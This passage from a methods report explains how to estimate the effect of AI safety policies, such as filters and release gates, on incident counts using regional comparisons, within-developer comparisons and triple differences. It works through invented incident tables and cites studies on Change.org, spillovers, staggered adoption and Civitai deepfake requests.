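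The Change.org study is a useful model of this design, although it examined an AI writing tool and not a safety policy. The tool's launch in Australia and its launch in the other three countries were 11 weeks apart. All four countries used the same platform, so a change to the whole website would have affected them all at once. The researchers confirmed the launch dates with the company and preregistered their main analysis.

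*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* also reports that the tool made petitions longer but changed the share that received a comment within 30 days by only −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). A safety filter could similarly change what a chatbot writes without changing how many people come to harm, so a study should measure both.

The researchers left out 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was testing the tool on some of its users, because they could not tell who had it, though the company would have known. A developer that switches on a safety feature for a random set of users can run a randomised trial, which would be better than any of the methods here.

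A regional comparison removes the effects of changes that reach the developer everywhere, such as a new model, a change of management or worldwide press attention, but not the effects of events in one region, such as an election or a local scandal. If the developer launches the feature first in a country where a scandal has just occurred, regression to the mean will make the feature look better than it is.

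Incidents are also much rarer than petitions. The study had 42,111 petitions in the 11 weeks, whereas a developer with 10 incidents a month would have about 25 in that time. If those incidents were spread across the four countries in proportion to population, only one or two would be in Australia. Some incidents would also be hard to assign to a country, because a user in Australia can harm someone in Britain.

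### Comparing harms within one developer

An analyst can also compare a harm that the policy targets with one it should not affect. If a developer adds a filter against hacking requests, for example, its hacking incidents could be compared with its defamation incidents. This removes the effect of anything that changes both counts by the same factor, such as growth in users or more press interest in the company. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro made a similar comparison when they found that deepfake activity had shifted between sites, using other kinds of pornography on the same site as donors.

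This comparison does not remove trends specific to the targeted harm. For example, hacking incidents might rise faster than defamation incidents at every company because models are getting better at hacking. The comparison also fails if the policy affects the harm it didn't target. A developer might move staff from preventing defamation to preventing hacking, or its new filter might make the model more cautious about everything.

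A release gate holds back the whole model, so it can change every kind of harm in every country at once. This leaves no comparison group within the developer unless the gate covers only some risks or regions.

### Triple differences

An analyst with data on both harms at both the treated developer and its rivals can combine the two comparisons. Write Δ for the change in the logarithm of the incident count. The triple-difference estimate is

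δ = (Δ for A's targeted harm − Δ for A's other harms) − (Δ for rivals' targeted harm − Δ for rivals' other harms)

Suppose A adds a filter against one kind of harm and its rivals do not:

| Incidents per year (invented) | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, targeted harm | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| A, other harms | 60 | 90 | 1.50 |
| Rivals, targeted harm | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Rivals, other harms | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |

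Comparing the targeted harm at A and its rivals gives 0.90/1.00 = 0.90, a reduction of 10%. This estimate is too small if A's incidents were growing faster than its rivals' in general, as its other harms suggest. Comparing the two kinds of harm within A gives 0.90/1.50 = 0.60, a reduction of 40%. This estimate is too large if the targeted harm was becoming less common relative to other harms everywhere, as the rivals' figures suggest. At the rivals, the targeted harm changed by a factor of 1.00/1.25 = 0.80 relative to other harms. The triple difference is therefore 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, a reduction of 25%.

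Olden and Møen (2022) show that the difference between two biased difference-in-differences estimates is unbiased if both have the same bias. The method therefore assumes that, without the filter, the targeted harm would have changed relative to other harms by the same factor at A as at its rivals. It does not require parallel trends between developers or between harms.

| Comparison | Trends it removes | Trends it leaves in |
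|---|---|---|
| Same harm, other developers | Those in the harm across the industry | Those at A |
| Same developer, other regions | Those at A everywhere | Those in one region |
| Same developer, other harms | Those in all of A's incidents | Those in the targeted harm |
| Triple difference | Those in all of A's incidents and those in the harm across the industry | Those in the targeted harm at A alone |

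Triple differences do not remove a trend specific to one kind of incident at one developer, and such a trend may be the most common reason for adopting a safety policy. A company has a run of incidents of one kind and responds with a measure against them. Suppose 10 of A's 40 earlier incidents came from a temporary spike, so its normal level was 30. Without any filter, A's general growth and the industry-wide change in the harm would have produced 30 × 1.50 × 0.80 = 36 incidents the next year. A had 36 incidents that year, so the whole 25% reduction could be regression to the mean.

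Triple differences also need more data. If the counts in the example are Poisson, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.35, versus 0.27 for the comparison between developers. The 95% interval around the 25% reduction runs from a 62% reduction to a 49% increase.

### Spillovers and staggered dates in a triple difference

Adding a third difference does not solve the problem of spillovers. *Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) shows that if a policy also affects the untargeted group in the place that adopted it, the triple difference equals the effect on the targeted group minus the effect on the untargeted one. If A's filter in the example also prevented a tenth of its other incidents, which would otherwise have risen to 100, the true reduction in the targeted harm would be 32.5%, and the estimate of 25% would be too small. If the filter instead pushed users towards other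 kinds of misuse, the estimate would be too large.

De Nicolò and colleagues propose adding a group that is in the same place but that the policy doesn't affect, even indirectly. They applied this to a special economic zone in southern Italy that offered tax credits to firms in certain industries. Employment rose by about 6.8% in those firms and by 3.8% in other industries that benefited indirectly. An ordinary triple difference understated the increase in the firms offered credits. An AI developer would need data on three kinds of harm: the kind the filter targets, kinds it might affect indirectly, and a kind it could not affect.

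The triple difference still assumes that the policy does not affect rival developers. If misuse moves from A to its rivals, it will mostly be the kind A has blocked, so the rivals' count for that harm will rise and the triple difference will overstate how well A's filter works. De Nicolò and colleagues find that when spillovers reach both groups, the ordinary method gives the right answer only if the spillovers cancel out.

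When a policy launch is staggered, an analyst using ordinary difference-in-differences can pool all the units that have not yet adopted the policy into one comparison group. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that this pooling can bias a triple difference. Suppose a developer launches its filter country by country, and the targeted harm makes up a larger share of incidents in some countries than in others. If the countries also have different trends, pooling them mixes those trends with the trend in the harm. The remedy is to estimate the effect separately against each group of countries still waiting for the filter, and then combine the estimates.

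The choice of method can change a conclusion. When Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna re-examined China's emissions trading scheme, a conventional regression gave a significant effect on the share of low-carbon patents, while their method gave a smaller effect that was not significant.

### Why public data rarely allow these comparisons

For a triple difference, an analyst needs the developer, type of harm and date of every incident, and, for a regional launch, the country. To convert counts to rates, the analyst also needs usage figures broken down the same way. Public databases contain too few incidents to divide this finely, and companies rarely publish usage in such detail.

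Platforms can have much better data. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests from Civitai's "bounty" system, in which users offer payment for AI content. They classified the requests by type and identified 323 for deepfakes of real people, or about 21 a month.

However, their series ends in January 2025, about four months before Civitai's ban. Extending it would let an analyst compare deepfake requests with other requests on the site, but adult content was already taking a growing share of requests before the ban. The analyst would need similar data from another platform to remove that trend with a triple difference, and Ghosh and colleagues note that comparable platforms have no bounty system.
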